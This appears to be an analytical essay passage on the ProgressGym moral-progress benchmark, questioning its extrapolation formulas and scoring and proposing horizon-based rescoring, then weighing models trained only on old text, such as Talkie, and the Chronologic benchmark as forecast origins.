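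The benchmark moves through history one century at a time. At each step, a method receives the preferences of the current century's model between pairs of answers and uses them to train a separate model. The simplest method, which we can call following, trains on the latest century's preferences unchanged, so it is the benchmark's persistence forecast. The other methods extrapolate the preferences to a later century and train on the result.

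First-order extrapolation fits a straight line through the last two centuries, and second-order extrapolation fits a parabola through the last three. The general formula seems to be one order too low. At first order, it sets the difference between successive centuries to zero, so the next century would be a copy of the latest one. That would make the method identical to following, which a footnote equates with order zero, whereas the theorem in Appendix H uses the straight line.

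Both curves behave oddly here, because each recorded preference is either +1 or −1. The line, projected one century ahead, gives

2 × latest − previous.

An unchanged preference stays at 1 or −1, and one that has just switched from −1 to +1 becomes +3. The line therefore never forecasts a switch. It only gives recently changed preferences three times the weight in training. The parabola, which the published runs project two centuries ahead, gives

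6 × latest − 8 × previous + 3 × the one before.

Suppose the model for one century accepts slavery and the models for the next two reject it. If rejection is coded as +1 and acceptance as −1, the forecast is 6 − 8 − 3 = −5, which is a return to accepting slavery with five times the normal weight. If the code follows the theorem, a lasting moral change leads second-order extrapolation to predict its reversal.

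### What the prediction score adds up

The prediction task, PG-Predict, uses cosine similarity to compare the trained model's 19 numbers with those of the century models. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions. For each century, the task takes the highest similarity to that century or any later one. The score is the sum of these values across all centuries and steps.

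Suppose three later centuries remain, and a model's similarities to them are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, in order of date. The highest value comes last, so it counts three times and the score is 2.70. A model with a similarity of 0.90 to all three centuries also scores 2.70, although it forecasts the first two better. Nobody can therefore recover a curve of skill by horizon from the score alone.

It is also unclear which centuries count toward the score. The pseudocode in Appendix F compares the model at every step with all the centuries, including past ones, so nine steps and nine centuries would give a maximum of 81. But Appendix D gives a maximum of 45, which is 9 + 8 + … + 1, as if each step counted only its own century and later ones. In the project's documentation, PKU-Alignment's *Judge* describes an evaluation at every step and a single final score, but not which centuries count.

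The published scores suggest yet another maximum for PG-Predict, 36. In PG-Follow, a simpler task that compares each step's model only with its own century, the best score is 7.03 out of 8, an average similarity of 0.88. The best PG-Predict score, 31.7, gives the same average if it is the sum of 36 similarities (8 + 7 + … + 1). The average would be 0.70 with 45 similarities and 0.39 with 81. This evidence is only circumstantial, so anyone adding a new result should check the code before comparing it with the published ones.

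### The results

Qiu and colleagues combined each method with two standard ways of training a model on preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a second model to score answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from the preference pairs directly. At each step, training either continued from the previous step's model or started afresh from the original one. These are the PG-Predict scores:

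| Method | DPO, continued | DPO, fresh | RLHF, continued | RLHF, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 31.7 | 31.3 | 23.3 | 16.8 |
| Line, one century ahead | 31.3 | 31.0 | 5.1 | 27.2 |
| Parabola, two centuries ahead | 30.1 | 29.8 | 18.1 | 29.5 |

With DPO, following came first in both columns, so "no change" was the best forecast. The gaps are small, and the published scores have no error bars.

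With RLHF, the best extrapolation scored 29.5 and the best following run 23.3. But extrapolation won only when training started afresh, and the parabola lost to following when training continued from step to step. Some runs also damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer questions, and the benchmark scores such rounds as zero. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the parabola did well because it was more stable. Their results on PG-Follow support this, because that task tests matching the present, where foresight can't explain an advantage, and the parabola still beat following under RLHF, by 6.8 to 4.3 with fresh starts. Even the best RLHF score is below the worst DPO score, so the training method mattered more than the choice of forecast.

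Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive, and say their century models seem to have limited ability to reflect historical values. In the first set of models, worldviews tended to differ more between centuries further apart, but scores on basic moral concerns were similar throughout. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that basic morality has been fairly stable. It could equally mean that the extra training barely changed Llama 3's original values. When asked about God and the King, the 13th-century model answered that in many monarchies "the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like a modern description of monarchy than a medieval person's own view. Qiu and colleagues later trained a second set of models to try to capture historical values better.

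Only one of the four text sources, Project Gutenberg, has anything from before 1473. A sample document dated 1269 is in modern English, so it must be a later translation and may reflect the translator's outlook. The mix of sources also changes from century to century, which can look like moral change, just as a new survey method can. Extrapolation can only strengthen or weaken views that people already hold. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot anticipate new moral concepts, which they think have been a main force in moral progress.

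### Rescoring the runs by horizon

Qiu and colleagues have released the text, the century models and questions from the moral evaluation, so a tester could produce a proper skill curve. At each origin, the tester would save the trained model's 19 numbers and compare them with one later century at a time. For a horizon of h centuries,

skill = 1 − (average squared distance from the trained model to the century h steps later) / (average squared distance from the origin's century model to the same target),

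with both averages taken over all origins. Comparisons with past centuries, or with the origin's own century, do not belong in the curve.

Squared distance works better here than cosine similarity, which is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers. Two lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 on average, so the 0.88 above is less impressive than it looks.

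The tester should also report results for a following model, because training never reproduces the target preferences exactly. If an extrapolating model does worse than the origin's century model, the forecast may be wrong or the training may have failed. Comparing the extrapolating model with a following model trained the same way helps to distinguish these causes.

The existing runs would fill only part of the curve. The line is extrapolated one century ahead and the parabola two, so each gives a fair test at only one horizon. To test other horizons, the tester would have to rerun the extrapolation with a different target. PKU-Alignment's *Quickstart* describes how to run the benchmark, using the smaller models by default.

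### How many windows nine centuries allow

A parabola needs three centuries of data, so the first origin is the 15th century. A horizon of h centuries then leaves 7 − h origins. Applying the earlier random-walk formula for overlap gives these counts:

| Horizon (centuries) | Windows | Windows that fit end to end | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2.3 |
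| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the one-century horizon meets the minimum of five effective windows, and it barely does. Its last window spans about 60 years instead of 100, measured from the midpoint of the 20th century to the midpoint of the 21st-century text, which stops in 2022. Excluding that window leaves five.

All six forecasts come from a single history. The collection is 99.94% English, and although it includes writing from several regions, Qiu and colleagues say that it does not represent most human cultures. Six correct forecasts would show that a method works on the moral history recorded in English, including whatever was peculiar to that history, but would provide little evidence about whether it works elsewhere.

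Training models at shorter intervals would help at shorter horizons. The text files are sorted by year, so a tester could train a model for every 25 years and test horizons of 25 or 50 years, which surveys are still too short to support. At a horizon of 100 years, the extra forecast origins would mostly produce overlapping windows.

### Models that have read only old text

The century models all started as Llama 3, so none of their forecast origins is free of leakage. Some developers avoid this by training a model from scratch only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They chose that cutoff because works from before then are out of copyright in the United States.

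Even this origin is not exact, because old books can carry modern introductions or the wrong date, and some later text got through the filter. Talkie can produce information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The stated horizon for a forecast of the first General Social Survey in 1972 is about 41 years, but the effective horizon could be closer to 25.

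The conversational version was more exposed to the present, because Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to judge its answers and to hold practice conversations with it. A tester should therefore prefer the base version. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, reduce this problem for their own model, TypewriterLM, by building its practice answers almost entirely from words in the old source documents. They also offer a direct check for leakage, in which a tester asks the model about events after its cutoff and counts a correct account as a leak.

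Levine and colleagues tested how well Talkie predicts the future by measuring its surprisal (how improbable it rates a text) on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. It probably rose not only because later events are harder to describe. When Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia, models trained on old text also had higher surprisal for events after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model's surprisal stayed comparatively flat.

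The levelling-off doesn't show that moral forecasts stop getting worse beyond that horizon, because surprise depends on every word in a description, including the names of people and machines that did not exist in 1930. Talkie might assign a low probability to a report of the 1967 Supreme Court ruling against bans on interracial marriage because it predicted that the bans would last, or because the names in the case were not in its training text. Only the first would be a moral forecast, and even that would not include a predicted share of Americans who would approve.

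A tester could ask Talkie for that share directly, using the General Social Survey's questions, and compare its answers with the survey's results from 1972 to 2024. That would cover horizons from about 40 years to more than 90. But the survey did not exist in 1930, so the persistence forecast would have no measured starting value, and the tester would have to use Talkie's estimate of opinion that year.

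More models of this kind would add clean origins, but their forecast windows would cover mostly the same history. The Ranke-4B family of models has five cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. At a horizon of 80 years, even its first and last windows share 47 years. If the cutoffs were evenly spaced, the five windows would count as about 1.4 independent ones. Ten models with the same cutoff would give ten forecasts of one outcome, which is useful for comparing the models but doesn't add windows. Models trained on other languages would help more if the societies that produced the text had reasonably separate moral histories.

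### How well models represent the past

Talkie's estimate of opinion in 1930 is useful only if the model represents that period well. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of ability with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a point of view. For example, one asks how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 would have judged the importance of the British official Thomas Macaulay to Western education in India. The correct answer credits Indians themselves, while one of the wrong answers, from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay.

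Talkie did best when the test measured which of several answers a model gave the highest probability, though it chose correctly on only 25% of the questions that call for a passage from a particular point of view. Modern commercial models did much better than Talkie when they had to write their own answers. In writing passages to fit a context, Talkie's conversational version scored 32.9 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90. Talkie's style was also about 13 years too modern on average, compared with about four years for GPT-6 Astra.

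The tester must therefore choose between the models that write most convincingly about 1930, which were also trained on information about later events, and Talkie, which has a cleaner forecast origin but is less reliable about its own time. Testers also cannot easily use Talkie for earlier origins. Underwood and colleagues point out that training on a century of text does not guarantee that a model can tell one decade from another, so asking Talkie to answer as of 1880 brings back the problem of pretend dates.

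The modern models' mistakes could also bias a forecast. Underwood and colleagues find that these models exaggerate whatever was most unlike the present, for example by making female characters too pious. If a model overstates how strict people were in 1880, moral change since then will look larger than it was, and a trend fitted to the model's answers will be too steep.

A model that writes in convincing period style may still represent the period poorly in other ways. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on old text raised its score for matching the style of the right date from 66 to 99, and for writing in context from 44 to 54. But its score for filling gaps in period texts fell from 66 to 39, and for knowledge and inference from 69 to 63. ProgressGym's century models are also modern models with further training on old text, so a medieval style would be weak evidence that they hold medieval values.

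*Chronologic* tests how well models imitate published writing, which came disproportionately from the elite. Underwood and colleagues note that a model meant to represent ordinary people in 1850 would need a very different test. The same problem affects any backtest that starts from books and ends with a survey. If Talkie's picture of 1930 comes from people who published and the 2024 result comes from a sample of all adults, part of the measured change comes from the difference between those two groups.
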